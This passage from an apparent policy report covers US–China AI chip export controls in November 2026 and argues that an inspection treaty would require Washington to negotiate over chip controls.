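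The United States tightened its own restrictions in the same week. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field. On 16 November BIS released the rule on rented chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

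The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces part of this difficulty to 2021 and 2022, when American concern shifted from the misuse of AI in general to China. The 2026 talks partly separate the two concerns again, since the governments can discuss terrorists and accidents while still competing over chips, which probably made the talks easier to begin. But chips are the main thing the United States could offer China in return for inspections, so a treaty like Belfield's would require Washington to negotiate over the chip controls it has so far kept out of the talks.
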